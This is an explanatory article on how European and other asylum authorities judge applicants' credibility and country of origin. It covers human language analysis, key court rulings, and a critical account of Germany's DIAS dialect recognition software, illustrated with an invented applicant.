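# Automated assessment of credibility and origin in asylum decisions

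## What an asylum authority must establish about a person

Refugee status determination is the procedure by which a state's asylum authority decides whether a person qualifies for international protection. Evidence is usually scarce. Many applicants arrive without identity papers, the authority cannot ask their home government about them without putting them or their relatives at risk, and the file may contain little besides their own statements. Officials therefore have to judge where an applicant comes from and assess credibility, which means deciding which of the applicant's statements to accept as facts. Since 2017, some authorities have done parts of both tasks with software that analyses a voice recording, a phone, a name or a transcript.

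### The refugee definition and the procedure

European Union law follows the definition of a refugee in the 1951 Refugee Convention. The *Practical Guide on Nationality* (2025), which the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) wrote for national case officers, gives the current wording. A refugee is someone outside their country of nationality who has a well-founded fear of being persecuted there because of their race, religion, political opinion, nationality, or membership of a "particular social group". They must also be unable to rely on that country's protection, or unwilling to do so because of that fear. For a stateless person, the country of former habitual residence replaces the country of nationality. Someone who falls outside this definition can still receive "subsidiary protection" if they would face a real risk of serious harm on return.

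An asylum claim goes through registration, a personal interview, an assessment of the evidence and a decision, according to *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures. Quo Vadis?*, a policy brief by Liontou, a caseworker in the Greek migration ministry. A refusal must come with written reasons, and the applicant can challenge it before a court or tribunal. The procedure rests on the rule of non-refoulement, which forbids a state to send a person back to persecution or comparable harm. A wrongful refusal can lead to that harm, which a later appeal cannot undo.

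### Nationality, ethnicity, residence and speech

Hamid is an invented applicant. His parents left Afghanistan before he was born, and he has their Afghan nationality. He grew up in Mashhad, in north-eastern Iran, and never became an Iranian citizen. He belongs to the Hazara, an ethnic minority in Afghanistan, and speaks Persian much as his Iranian classmates did. He has criticised the Taliban online under his own name. He says armed men questioned him about it on one of several visits to relatives in Herat, in western Afghanistan.

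Hamid's nationality, the legal bond between a person and a state, is Afghan. He is ethnically Hazara and lived in Iran, which was also his place of socialisation, meaning where he learned to speak as he does. In refugee law, only his nationality determines his country of origin. EUAA states that a person can hold a nationality without ever having set foot in the country. Ethnicity matters separately as a possible reason for persecution. In that context, EU law confusingly uses "nationality" in a wider sense that includes cultural, ethnic and linguistic identity.

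These distinctions can change the outcome of a claim. The authority has to assess Hamid's fear of the Taliban against conditions in Afghanistan. But if his nationality remains unclear after both sides have done their part, the authority may treat him much as it would a stateless person and assess his fear in relation to Iran, where he used to live. The Taliban do not rule Iran, so his claim would probably fail even though no one had found that he said anything false.

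Nationality also decides which procedure applies. For applications made since 12 June 2026, EU states must use an accelerated procedure for applicants whose nationality has a protection rate of 20 percent or lower. The same ground can lead to a border procedure and to an appeal that does not automatically suspend the decision, though there are exceptions, such as for unaccompanied children. Recording the wrong nationality can therefore leave an applicant with less time and fewer safeguards, as well as damage the claim itself.

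Officials usually test a claimed origin by asking the applicant about the place. Vallorani (2026), in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence*, lists the usual topics: the geography of the home village, local customs, political institutions and daily life. EUAA's list includes currency, television channels and the names of local shops. Hamid would answer questions about Afghan shops badly and questions about Iranian ones very well. EUAA says proof of long residence in a country is normally enough to support a claim to its nationality, provided nothing points to another nationality or to statelessness. This is sensible because most people grow up in the country whose nationality they hold, but a childhood elsewhere does not disprove a claim to nationality. For applicants like Hamid, the agency advises asking instead about why the family lived abroad, its ties to the diaspora and its dealings with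 the consulate.

An authentic passport could settle the matter by itself, but many applicants have none. In Germany, 54.2 percent of first-time applicants in 2018 could show no valid passport, passport substitute or identity card, and in the first quarter of 2019 the share was 55.4 percent. Biselli and Beckmann (2019) took both figures from government answers to parliament, for a study that a German civil rights organisation published while preparing lawsuits over phone searches. The figures include people whose documents the German authority does not accept because they come from regions where officials can hardly tell genuine documents from forgeries. A missing passport is poor evidence that an applicant is hiding something, because there are many other possible reasons for it. Some people lose their papers on the way, others have them confiscated by smugglers, and in some countries few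 people own a passport at all. EUAA also lists discriminatory refusals to issue papers, collapsed administrations and applicants' fear of their own officials.

### How an authority decides what to believe

A companion guide on evidence (EUAA, 2024) divides the work into three steps. The officer first gathers the evidence and breaks the claim into "material facts". In Hamid's case these would be his Afghan nationality, his online criticism of the Taliban and the questioning in Herat. The officer then accepts or rejects each fact. Finally, the officer assesses the risk to the applicant on return, using only the accepted facts.

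For the second step officers use credibility indicators:

- whether the account has enough detail, and detail specific to the person telling it;
- whether it is consistent within itself and with the applicant's earlier statements and documents;
- whether it agrees with information about the country of origin and with other outside evidence;
- whether it is plausible, which EUAA wants officers to apply with caution and never on its own, because unlikely events do happen.

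The list deliberately omits demeanour. EUAA instructs officers never to treat tone of voice, eye contact or facial expression as a sign of credibility, because their meaning varies with culture, personality and psychological condition. *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases* (Baade and Gölz, 2023) examined 236 court decisions and found that judges still relied on the applicant's conduct, which research has discredited as a guide to credibility, alongside accepted criteria such as consistency and detail.

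The applicant and the authority share the duty to establish the facts. The applicant must make a genuine effort to supply what is within reach. The authority must investigate, obtain information about the country of origin and give the applicant a chance to explain apparent contradictions before relying on them. Berlit, Doerig and Storey (2015) conclude from the duty to consider each person's circumstances that a decision-maker would be wrong to disbelieve a man merely because he did not mention his sexual orientation at the first opportunity.

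An applicant whose statements have no other support may get the benefit of the doubt. The EU directive that applied until a regulation replaced it in July 2026 lists five conditions for this in its chapter *Assessment of Applications for International Protection*. The applicant must have made a genuine effort to support the application; submitted everything available and explained what is missing; given a coherent and plausible account that does not conflict with known information; applied as early as possible or had good reason for delay; and established general credibility. Because of the last condition, the rule helps only applicants whom the officer already largely believes.

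For the risk on return, the EUAA's standard is a "reasonable degree of likelihood", which is well short of certainty. Canada's is lower still, since a claimant need only show "more than a mere possibility" of persecution. But Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims* that Canadian claimants must first prove each underlying fact to be more likely than not. Suppose an adjudicator thinks it 45 percent likely that Hamid is Afghan, and thinks that an Afghan with his record would face a 40 percent risk of persecution. The combined chance of persecution is 0.45 × 0.40, or 18 percent, well above a mere possibility. Hamid still loses because 45 percent is below "more likely than not", so the adjudicator never considers the risk.

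Evans Cameron, a Canadian legal scholar, described a standard of proof as a choice about which mistake is worse, in a talk summarised in a conference report by UNSW (2023). There is a strong preference in criminal law for resolving doubt in favour of the accused, but no such clear preference in refugee law, even though a wrongful refusal can have the gravest consequences.

### Truth, credibility, lying and mistakes

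These rules give officers no direct way to know what happened. The EUAA concedes that officers may not be able to establish the truth and asks them to decide whether they can reasonably accept a fact as credible. Under that test, officers can reject a true account or accept a well-prepared false one.

Hamid lies only if he says something he believes is false in order to deceive. Suppose he dates the questioning in Herat to the last weeks of the year 1400 in the solar calendar that Iranians use. That is early 2022, but because 1400 began in March 2021, a hurried interpreter may give the year as "2021". If Hamid later names the right month by the Western calendar, his file will contain a contradiction, although he told the truth both times. He might also have misremembered which visit it was. Even if he does lie about one thing, he might be telling the truth about another. If he invents a childhood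 in Kabul because he fears that officials will take him for an Iranian, he is lying about where he lived, but he is still an Afghan national.

Memory research supports the innocent explanations. People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, so some inconsistency between tellings is unavoidable. According to the research that EUAA summarises, memory is highly unreliable for dates, durations, frequency, exact names, the wording of conversations and the look of everyday objects such as coins. Repeated events blend into a general picture of how such things usually went, so a man who visited Herat several times may struggle to tell one visit from another. Asylum applicants have to tell the same story at least twice, often years after the event, and retelling it tends to bring up new details and drop old ones.

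Trauma, which is much more common among applicants than in the general population, disturbs memory further. It can leave people with fragments they cannot put in order, or with smells and sounds but no memory of the events around them, and some people recall a few moments in extraordinary detail. Others describe terrible events without visible emotion, which an officer assessing demeanour may take for indifference or invention. Credibility indicators such as detail and coherence still have some value, because people generally describe real experiences in more detail and more coherently than invented ones. But a contradiction is evidence of lying only to the extent that liars contradict themselves more often than honest people with damaged memories and imperfect interpreters do.

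### How consistent the human decisions are

Evans Cameron and colleagues report that in recent years some Canadian adjudicators accepted all or nearly all of the claims they heard, while others rejected every one. This gap does not by itself prove arbitrariness, because adjudicators may hear different kinds of cases. Differences between cases are less likely to explain a second example, in which one adjudicator heard claims from a single family in two hearings a few hours apart. The adjudicator reached opposite conclusions, even though the evidence, the people the relatives feared and their grounds for fearing them were identical.

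Adjudicators also have almost no chance to learn from their mistakes. Nobody can observe what would have happened to accepted refugees had they been refused, and authorities rarely find out what happened to the people they sent back. Some decision-makers still report considerable confidence in their decisions.

### The case for machine help

Governments mostly justify automated assessment by the number of applications and the need to decide them quickly. Germany received almost half a million first applications in 2015, more than twice as many as the year before, and Biselli and Beckmann record 337,331 first-time cases still open at the end of that year. Staff representatives complained publicly that the German asylum office had rushed new employees through short courses. The office was also embarrassed by having granted protection in 2016 to a German soldier who had posed as a Syrian. Across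 the EU, the number of first-time applicants fell from 1.1 million in 2023 to 669,365 in 2025, according to figures that Collado Lopez cites, but procedures remain long and costly. The EU's migration strategy of January 2026 promotes digital tools and AI as a way to improve the "quality, consistency and timeliness" of decisions.

Of these aims, consistency is the easiest to misunderstand. A program that gives every Afghan from Mashhad the same wrong answer is consistent. It would remove the variation between adjudicators but might leave applicants like Hamid worse off, because at least some officers would have thought to ask about his parents. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?*, an article in the *International Journal of Refugee Law*, suggests in its abstract that AI might have a role in supporting credibility assessment, provided that people understand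 it as one component of a humanitarian context.

Evans Cameron and colleagues argue, more unusually, that statistical models could help reduce wrongful refusals, although they do not expect the predictions to be accurate. A well-built model gives a measure of uncertainty with its estimate, and because data on refugee claims are so poor, the range would be very wide. Seeing that range might make an adjudicator less overconfident. They draw on the example of medical triage, where software can choose the more urgent category when the right one is uncertain. In one company's trial on written test cases, the software's triage advice was safe 97 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent for doctors.

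They say the idea would backfire under present law, because the claimant has to prove the case and an adjudicator with more doubts would refuse more people. They therefore add a legal condition. The adjudicator should compare the claimant's explanation of the evidence with the best rival explanation, and accept the claimant's unless the rival is decidedly more persuasive. If "Afghan who grew up in Iran" and "Iranian" explained Hamid's answers equally well, he would lose under present law but win under their rule.

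The legal half of this proposal looks stronger than the technical half, and it would protect Hamid without any software. Developers would need to know how often the software's estimates are wrong, but the lack of outcome data that keeps adjudicators from learning would also keep developers from checking. The triage trial had test cases with a known diagnosis, and asylum files have no equivalent. A model trained on past decisions would mainly capture how far adjudicators disagree with one another, which is worth knowing but doesn't measure the chance that a claim is true.

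Authorities have adopted narrower tools, most of which address a single fact or task. Since 2017, BAMF, Germany's federal asylum office, has used DIAS, a dialect recognition system that assigns a speech recording to one of a fixed set of language varieties. Elsewhere, human language analysts do this task. BAMF also runs software that converts names into Latin script and compares them with the claimed origin. In phone data extraction, officials copy the data on an applicant's device and receive a report on details such as the country codes of contacts. Deception detection, which developers have tried out at borders, is meant to detect lying from the face, voice or gaze. Other programs process the text of a claim. Dutch caseworkers have one that finds similar earlier applications, and the British Home Office has tested one that summarises interview transcripts.

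## Speech as evidence of where someone comes from

Since 1993, long before any of them had software for the task, governments have commissioned language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO), in which human experts examine how an applicant speaks. *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin* (Patrick, Schmid and Zwaan, 2019) puts the number of analyses at around 10,000 a year. Germany commissioned 1,405 in 2016, up from 431 in 2015, according to *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (Associated Press, 2017). Dialect recognition software such as DIAS also infers origin from speech, so most objections to the human method apply to it too.

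The Dutch immigration service, IND, makes the main case for the method on the website of *CELIA*, its EU-funded project on language assessment. People acquire their language skills over a lifetime. Unlike a passport, these skills cannot be stolen or left behind, and nobody can learn them in a few weeks. A truthful applicant without papers can therefore still offer evidence, and a false claim is hard to prepare. The manager of Sprakab, a Swedish company that has analysed speech for several governments, told a British tribunal that its reports supported the applicant in about 60 percent of cases.

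To get from a voice to a finding against an applicant, an authority needs five premises:

1. The recording shows how the person normally speaks.
2. That speech belongs to an identifiable language variety.
3. The variety points to a place of socialisation.
4. The place points to a nationality.
5. A mismatch with the claimed nationality suggests a false claim.

In Hamid's case, an analyst could get the first three right, correctly place him in Mashhad, and still contribute to a wrongful refusal.

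### How an analysis proceeds

The applicant usually talks to an interviewer by phone for about twenty minutes. The questions cover family, food, festivals and the home area, but avoid the reasons for seeking asylum. The linguist Yaron Matras has examined around five hundred reports and led a team that wrote counter-reports for applicants. In *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* (2023), he criticises these interviews because many questions produce answers of a word or two, such as the name of a dish, so analysts hear little of the connected speech that would reveal a person's grammar. Dutch officials interview applicants face to face for about an hour.

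At Sprakab, an analyst who generally speaks the language listens for revealing features and discusses them with a linguist. Together they decide whether the features indicate an origin, and grade their conclusion as certain, most likely, likely or possible. Verified, another Swedish company, assesses each recording against two hypotheses, one for the nationality the applicant claims and one for an alternative.

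### From a recording to a language variety

The best support for the first premise is that few people can keep up a dialect that isn't their own. Matras lists signs that a speaker is trying to do so. An Egyptian posing as a Syrian may know that Syrians say *mu* for "not", but put it before a verb, where a Syrian would say *ma*. Other speakers switch dialects mid-phrase to correct themselves, or avoid basic words such as "town" and "girl". These signs are good evidence of pretence when several occur together and nothing in the applicant's life explains them.

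Honest speakers also change how they talk. The linguist Monika Schmid said in a 2014 lecture, summarised by the University of Oslo, that people normally adapt to whoever they are talking to and tend to drop a rural dialect in front of officials. According to *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), written for governments by the Language and National Origin Group, an international group of linguists, dialect speakers often shift towards the standard language when the interpreter speaks it, intentionally or not. Applicants may also repeat a word merely because the interviewer has just used it, as Schmid pointed out in a comment quoted by SiliconANGLE (2017).

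Sometimes the recording captures the wrong language. In a case that Matras describes, Verified's interviewer spoke Kurmanji Kurdish for about five minutes with a 17-year-old from Qamishli in northern Syria. The interviewer then told him to continue in his "mother tongue", which in Kurdish is literally "the language of your mother". The boy hesitated and explained that his mother came from Iraq and had spoken Sorani Kurdish to him. The interviewer refused to give further guidance, so the boy continued in Sorani. Verified reported that he could not speak Kurmanji and that the results were "with certainty" inconsistent with a Syrian background. The Home Office refused him asylum and withdrew its decision only after a counter-analyst supplied a full transcript.

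The second premise is strongest when analysts look for combinations of features. In Arabic, for example, people in North Africa, Egypt and the southern Levant say *miš* for "not" before an adjective, so the word alone is weak evidence of origin, however often a speaker uses it. But if the same speaker also uses a hard *g* where most other Arabic dialects have a *j* sound, an Egyptian background becomes highly probable. Each feature is used in its own area, and the analyst looks for the place where those areas overlap.

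A sample of dialect can fit a large area. Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, asked 33 people, three from each of 11 Arab countries, whether a speaker of their country's dialect could have written each of 978 dialectal tweets. They grouped the countries into five regions and found that 56 percent of the tweets were acceptable in more than one region, and 12 percent in all five. Speech should be easier to place than text, because writing hides much of the pronunciation and an interview contains many more sentences than a tweet. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a handful of words.

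Iranian Persian and Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan, have no sharp boundary between them. When BAMF extended its software to Farsi, Dari and Pashto, the computational linguist Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, the source of most of BAMF's training data, objected. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* reports his view that there is no well-defined difference between a language and a dialect, and that, as far as he knew, Dari and Pashto were even less standardised than European languages. He therefore thought that drawing "bright lines" between the everyday speech of the three groups was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages.

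His objection is weaker for Pashto, a separate language that Persian speakers can't understand without learning it. Persian and Dari shade into each other gradually, but a speaker from Tehran still sounds different from one from Kabul. People from places in between, such as Herat and Mashhad, are the hardest to tell apart because their local speech has much in common. Any boundary an analyst or programmer draws will misclassify some speakers.

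Linguists may know too little about the speech of small minorities, such as the Bajuni of Somalia. Derek Nurse, a specialist in Swahili dialects, reviewed about 50 Sprakab reports and 20 interview recordings. He described Bajuni language and society as fluid after years of upheaval, and thought it unwise to use a Sprakab report in any legal decision on whether someone was a Somali Bajuni. A British tribunal noted his criticism but declined to treat him as an expert witness because he had not given live evidence on the disputed facts.

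### From a variety to a country

People generally learn to speak from the communities they grow up and live in, which is why the Language and National Origin Group accepted that language analysis can sometimes identify the country of socialisation. But many communities extend across borders. Hazaras in Afghanistan and Pakistan speak the same variety of Persian, Hazaragi, and ethnic Armenians in Armenia and Azerbaijan share a standard form of Armenian. For such cases, the group wanted analysts to specify in advance which features, if any, distinguish speech on the two sides of the border, and to find a reliable way of eliciting them. If there are no such features, or none occur in the recording, the analyst should report that language analysis cannot determine which side the speaker comes from.

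Analysts have not always been careful. In an Australian case from 2001, they concluded that an applicant who used Hazaragi words came from Pakistan. Their grounds included that the applicant used one Urdu word and one Iranian word, and pronounced "Afghanistan" and "dollar" with an Urdu accent. Wilson (2016), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, checked the tribunal's decision and found that the analysts had given other grounds, but mostly as sweeping statements without examples.

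Other applicants have lived in several places. One young man said he came from a Syrian village two kilometres from the Iraqi border, left for a refugee camp in Iraq at eight, and later worked in Iraq. Sprakab found Iraqi features in his Kurmanji and no clear influence from Arabic, and concluded that he was not from Syria. Its consultant came from Armenia, had never been to Syria and knew no Arabic. Matras reports that a counter-analysis found a Syrian form for "my mother", an Iraqi one for "here", and several Arabic loanwords that Sprakab had missed. This mixture fitted the life he had described, and the tribunal accepted it.

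Children can also lose a language, despite what IND says. Schmid cited research on adults adopted from Korea by French families between the ages of three and nine, who no longer recognised even simple Korean words. They had been cut off from Korean completely, so they are an extreme case, and a child who flees with relatives will usually keep more of the language. But Schmid thinks children who emigrate alone nearly always lose their first language. Adults' speech can also change during years of travel, before anyone records it. IND itself advises authorities to record applicants early and to obtain their residential history.

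The fourth premise is true of most people but not of Hamid. Sprakab's manager agreed in evidence that language analysis cannot determine nationality, and IND acknowledges the problem of people who moved away when young. Manzotti writes in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* that decision-makers still generally use the results to decide nationality, openly or implicitly. She would rather they asked the kind of family questions that EUAA recommends, and whether the applicant has had access to rights that a state reserves for its nationals.

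### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch between an applicant's speech and their claimed origin is strongest as evidence of a false claim when nothing in their own account could explain it. Matras gives the example of someone who claims to come from Aleppo and mentions no connection with Egypt or Egyptians, but uses the Egyptian hard *g*. The same feature is much weaker evidence if the applicant's history could explain it.

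The choice of alternative origin matters too. According to Matras, the alternative Verified considered for Syrians was always Egypt if they spoke Arabic and Iraq if they spoke Kurdish. Saying *sana* for "year" instead of the Syrian *sine* therefore counted as evidence of Egyptian origin, although *sana* is also the standard Arabic form that people use in formal settings. Verified concluded that a man who said he came from Daraa, in southern Syria, was Egyptian, partly because he replaced the *q* sound with a catch in the throat, as almost all city dwellers in the Levant do. The counter-analysts had him say more than a hundred phrases, compared them with recordings from Daraa and Cairo, and found that his speech was much closer to Daraa's. On appeal, the judge noted that Verified had not named any exclusively Egyptian feature.

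A comparison of two hypotheses can show which one fits the recording better, but not whether either is true. If an applicant grew up in Palestine, or in both Syria and Egypt, a test of Syria against Egypt will still favor one of the two.

Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, defend the approach. They see a language analyst's role as essentially the same as that of a forensic expert in a criminal case, which is to test the claim the client has asked about rather than reconstruct the person's life. They argue that the influence of other languages and dialects on a person is unknowable and that analysts should look for the primary place of socialisation. They also criticise the database that Matras's team used for comparison for having at most two or three speakers per location. Matras concedes some of this, but replies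 that Verified usually relies on one person's impressions for an entire country.

The argument for keeping to the client's question is reasonable insofar as it stops experts from speculating, but it doesn't justify a question that leaves out the applicant's account. If a man says he spent his childhood in two countries, the question should be whether he did.

### Linguists, native speakers and error rates

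Linguists have argued for two decades about who is competent to judge an asylum seeker's origin from speech. The 2004 guidelines reserved this work for qualified linguists with up-to-date expertise in the language concerned. They compared native speakers to tennis players, who can play well without being able to analyse their muscle movements. They also called for conclusions to be expressed in words such as "likely", never in percentages.

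Forensic phoneticians disagreed, and in 2009 their international association endorsed a role for educated native speakers supervised by linguists. Native speakers may notice habits of pronunciation that no textbook records, and many of the languages in question have hardly any linguists who speak them natively. Matras does not dispute that native speakers are useful, but thinks companies rely on untrained ones because they are cheap. One of Verified's consultants identified an applicant as Egyptian by his "melody dialect accent", but gave no example that anyone could check.

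In 2009, Wilson played recordings of seven people speaking English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria, to 42 listeners and asked whether each speaker was Ghanaian. Ghanaians without linguistic training were right 86 percent of the time. Excluding "unsure" answers, academic phoneticians scored 81 percent, linguistics students 68 percent and professional language analysts 55 percent. Listeners in every group were more likely to mistake a Nigerian for a Ghanaian than to reject a Ghanaian. Their confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy.

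The professionals were working without their usual methods. None of them knew the language varieties, the recordings were short, and some would normally have consulted a native speaker. Their poor result is therefore weak evidence of the error rate in real cases, though it shows how badly an analyst can do with unfamiliar varieties.

Language analyses in real asylum cases can seldom be checked, because the person's true origin is rarely known. An exception arose in the Netherlands in 2007, when an amnesty let people who had been refused asylum reveal their true identities without losing the right to stay. The Dutch immigration service (IND) could then check 124 of its old analyses. *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis* (Cambier-Langeveld, 2010) examined eight of them in which an outside expert had written a counter-report. IND's analysts, who were native speakers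 supervised by a linguist, had correctly rejected the claimed origin in all eight, though in one they named the wrong alternative. The six counter-experts had reached the right conclusion in only one case, where the expert was both a linguist and a native speaker. They could not determine the origin in two cases and had supported a false claim in five.

The study's result is a serious embarrassment for the counter-experts. But the linguist Maaike Verrips pointed out that all eight applicants had made false claims. An analyst who rejected everybody would also have scored eight out of eight, so the study can't show how often the IND's analysts wrongly reject truthful people.

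In the 1990s, Sweden's migration board and the company Eqvator, which was evaluating its own work, carried out larger evaluations and reported success in 78 of 90 cases (87 percent), 40 of 49 (82 percent) and 40 of 45 (89 percent). They counted an analysis as a success if the country it pointed to accepted the person. A border official may admit a non-national or turn away a national, so these figures do not measure accuracy either.

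There is no sound estimate of how often human analysts reject a truthful applicant. Cambier-Langeveld concluded from her cases that qualifications, language background and confidence don't show how able an analyst is, and that only testing does. Wilson's results support this. Both sides in the dispute would do well to take such tests, but when Wilson later asked five agencies to take part in a study of their methods, too few cooperated for it to go ahead.

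### What the UK Supreme Court required

The leading British judgment is the UK Supreme Court's *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014). MN and KY said they belonged to a minority clan from Mogadishu, in Somalia. Sprakab attributed their speech to Kenya, and the Home Office refused them asylum. After an 18-minute phone call, analysts reported that KY's variety of Somali was "with certainty" not from Somalia and that her knowledge of her home area sounded "rehearsed". One of the analysts was an interpreter with a law degree who had last been in Somalia in 1990.

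While the appeals of MN and KY were pending, a tribunal heard another dispute about Sprakab and issued general guidance. It said that "little more" would be needed to decide where an applicant came from if a clear and detailed analysis reached its conclusion with certainty or near certainty. The judge who then heard the two appeals treated this guidance as settling the matter and dismissed both.

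The Supreme Court disagreed. Tribunals must examine the reasoning in each report in the light of all the evidence, and should give weight to the strength of that reasoning and not to the analyst's confidence. The judges also thought that the remarks on KY's knowledge were those of an advocate and not of an independent expert. KY won her case, and MN's went back to the tribunal. For future reports the Court set out several expectations:

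- The tribunal must be able to check the data from which analysts infer where people use a dialect.
- The Home Office must give the recording to any expert who acts for the applicant.
- Analysts may comment on an applicant's local knowledge only if they show their own expertise, explain its source and identify the specific error.
- They must not offer an opinion on whether the applicant is credible.
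- They may remain anonymous only if the tribunal is satisfied that there is good reason for it and that it does not harm the applicant's case.

The Court held that Sprakab, the language analysis company, had shown acceptable expertise and method, and that tribunals could accept this unless the evidence in a particular case suggested otherwise. That finding came from the earlier dispute, in which the tribunal had heard little direct evidence from critics. No court had error rates to consider.

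The Home Office had meanwhile made Verified its main supplier. Between 2014 and 2020 Matras's team wrote counter-reports for several dozen appeals against refusals that relied on Verified or Sprakab, and as far as Matras knows all of them succeeded. These appeals can't be used to estimate a general error rate, because someone had chosen to contest them with expert help. They show that good counter-evidence can overturn a report, but a counter-expert needs the recording. Since 2020, according to Matras, the Home Office has often been unable or reluctant to hand it over, sometimes even when a tribunal ordered it.

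## Automatic dialect recognition in Germany and its planned successors

DIAS, BAMF's dialect recognition software, does only a small part of a language analyst's work. It supplies only the second of the five premises that lead from a voice to a finding against an applicant, namely that the speech belongs to an identifiable variety. Officials have to supply the rest. Germany is the only country actively using such software, according to Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), but other European authorities are interested in it and some are planning their own tools.

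### Two minutes on the phone

Suppose Hamid, the Afghan who grew up in Iran, applies for asylum in Germany. BAMF uses DIAS for applicants aged 14 or over who have no identity documents, or whose documents look forged or improperly obtained, if they speak a language the software covers. Hamid has no passport and speaks Persian, so BAMF would use DIAS in his case. In 2025, 65.4 percent of first-time applicants in Germany, and 63.5 percent of the Afghans among them, had no passport, passport substitute or identity card, according to the Bundestag paper *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), in which the government answers questions from members of parliament.

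BAMF records Hamid's speech when he files his application, before his interview. Its staff tutorial, *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), describes the steps. An official enters Hamid's case number and an office phone number, and the system rings that phone. An interpreter passes on the instructions. After a tone, the official hands Hamid the receiver, and he describes a picture in his mother tongue for at least two minutes, as fluently and in as much detail as he can. The official then presses the hash key to end the recording and waits for the result. BAMF's earlier recording instructions also let applicants talk about a subject of their choice.

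The result page also rates the recording's quality, including how many seconds of speech it contains and how loud the speech is relative to the noise. If either is inadequate, the page marks it in dark red and, according to the tutorial, staff should record again. Otherwise the official presses a button that sends the report to Hamid's case file.

The report gives a percentage for each likely dialect. In Beck's example, it reads 85 percent Gulf Arabic, 10 percent Levantine and 5 percent Maghrebi. Hamid's report might read 80 percent Farsi (the Persian of Iran) and 20 percent Dari.

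Hamid's interviewer reads the report before the interview. If it points to a different country from the one the applicant named, BAMF's instructions require the interviewer to raise the contradiction and let the applicant explain. Hamid can then say that he grew up in Iran. DIAS will have classified his speech correctly, but BAMF will still count the report in its statistics as not supporting the applicant.

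If serious doubts about nationality remain after the interview, BAMF can commission a report from a human expert, who works from a new recording. It does so only in exceptional cases and keeps no count of them.

### From a recording to percentages

DIAS runs on a commercial product, Nuance Speech Suite. Beck lists three techniques it uses: i-vectors, statistics on the distribution of phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words), and syntax analysis. BAMF's short replies to Beck's freedom of information request gave no detail, but the first two techniques are standard and generally work as follows.

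For an i-vector, software cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and measures how the energy in each slice is spread over low and high frequencies. It then compares the slices with a background model, a set of perhaps a thousand or two typical sounds that developers have derived from many speakers. For every typical sound, the software calculates how this recording differs from the average. That produces a list of tens of thousands of numbers, M, which is too long to compare reliably with anything. The method therefore compresses it by assuming that

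M = m + Tw

where m is the average over all speakers, T is a matrix that describes the main ways in which the training recordings differ from one another, and w is the i-vector, usually a few hundred numbers long. If Egyptian speakers' i-vectors lie close together and Iraqi speakers' lie elsewhere, the software can check which group a new recording is nearer to.

An i-vector reflects everything that makes one recording unlike another, including the speaker's age and sex, a cold, the phone line and the room. Developers use recordings with known dialects to find which of these differences indicate dialect. But if most of the Iraqi training recordings came over poor phone lines, for instance, the software may treat a poor line as a sign of Iraqi speech.

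Phoneme statistics are easier to relate to what a linguist does. A program first converts the recording into a sequence of sounds, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. From the training data it already has an estimate, for each dialect d, of how often one sound follows another. The score for a dialect is the sum

log P(s₂ | s₁, d) + log P(s₃ | s₂, d) + …

A speaker who keeps using the Egyptian hard *g* will score higher for Egyptian than for Levantine. Unlike a linguist, the program doesn't identify which sounds the speaker picked up from an interpreter or at a former workplace.

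Finally, the software converts the scores into percentages. In a system with a closed set of labels, the usual formula is

P(d | recording) = fit(d) × prior(d) ÷ the sum of fit × prior over all labels

Here "fit" is how well the dialect's model matches the recording, and "prior" is how common the developers assume the dialect to be. Because of the division, the percentages always add up to 100, even if every model fits badly. Suppose the priors are equal, and one recording has a fit of 0.8 with Gulf Arabic and 0.2 with all the other labels together. A second recording, of a speaker whose dialect has no label, has a fit of 0.008 with Gulf Arabic and 0.002 with all the others together. The software will report 80 percent Gulf Arabic for both recordings.

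BAMF has a partial safeguard against this. DIAS contains background models of 19 further languages and can report "other language" or "other dialect". This should work well for speakers of Turkish, one of the 19. It is less likely to help speakers of Sudanese Arabic, whose speech resembles Egyptian or Gulf Arabic far more than Bulgarian, Korean or any other background language. The government's answers to parliament do not specify how poor the fit must be before the software reports "other dialect".

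In its instructions, BAMF called the procedure *Sprachbiometrie*, or language biometrics. The name makes it easy to confuse with speaker recognition, which tests whether two recordings come from the same person. DW's *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin* (2017) reported that BAMF would use the same technology that financial firms use to verify callers. The two tasks share methods, including i-vectors, which researchers first developed for speaker recognition. But a bank compares a caller with an earlier recording of the customer and looks for features peculiar to that person, while dialect recognition has to ignore those features and find the ones the person shares with other speakers of the dialect. DIAS can't establish who Hamid is, and success at verifying bank customers is no evidence that it can tell where he grew up.

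### Languages and training data

BAMF's early instructions allowed DIAS for four kinds of Arabic (Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf) and for a list of other languages that included Japanese, Italian and Canadian French. Few asylum seekers speak these three, so the list probably reflected what the supplier already had available. The instructions did not include Maghrebi Arabic, spoken in north-west Africa, although Algerians and Moroccans later became two of the largest groups BAMF tested. BAMF (2022) confirmed in a reply to questions about the software that the Arabic model by then covered Maghrebi.

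BAMF added Dari, Farsi and Pashto at the end of July 2022 and dropped Pashto in April 2023. Dari, Farsi and five kinds of Arabic remain. A Kurdish model was planned in 2022, but neither the government in November 2023 nor Beck in 2026 listed Kurdish among the languages in use.

The fullest account of the training data is in the government's answer to parliament of August 2022, the Bundestag paper *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Apart from the Linguistic Data Consortium's recordings, a small number came from Clickworker, a German firm. The totals were:

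| Variety | Training recordings |
|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 |
| Pashto | 5,404 |
| Farsi | 1,759 |
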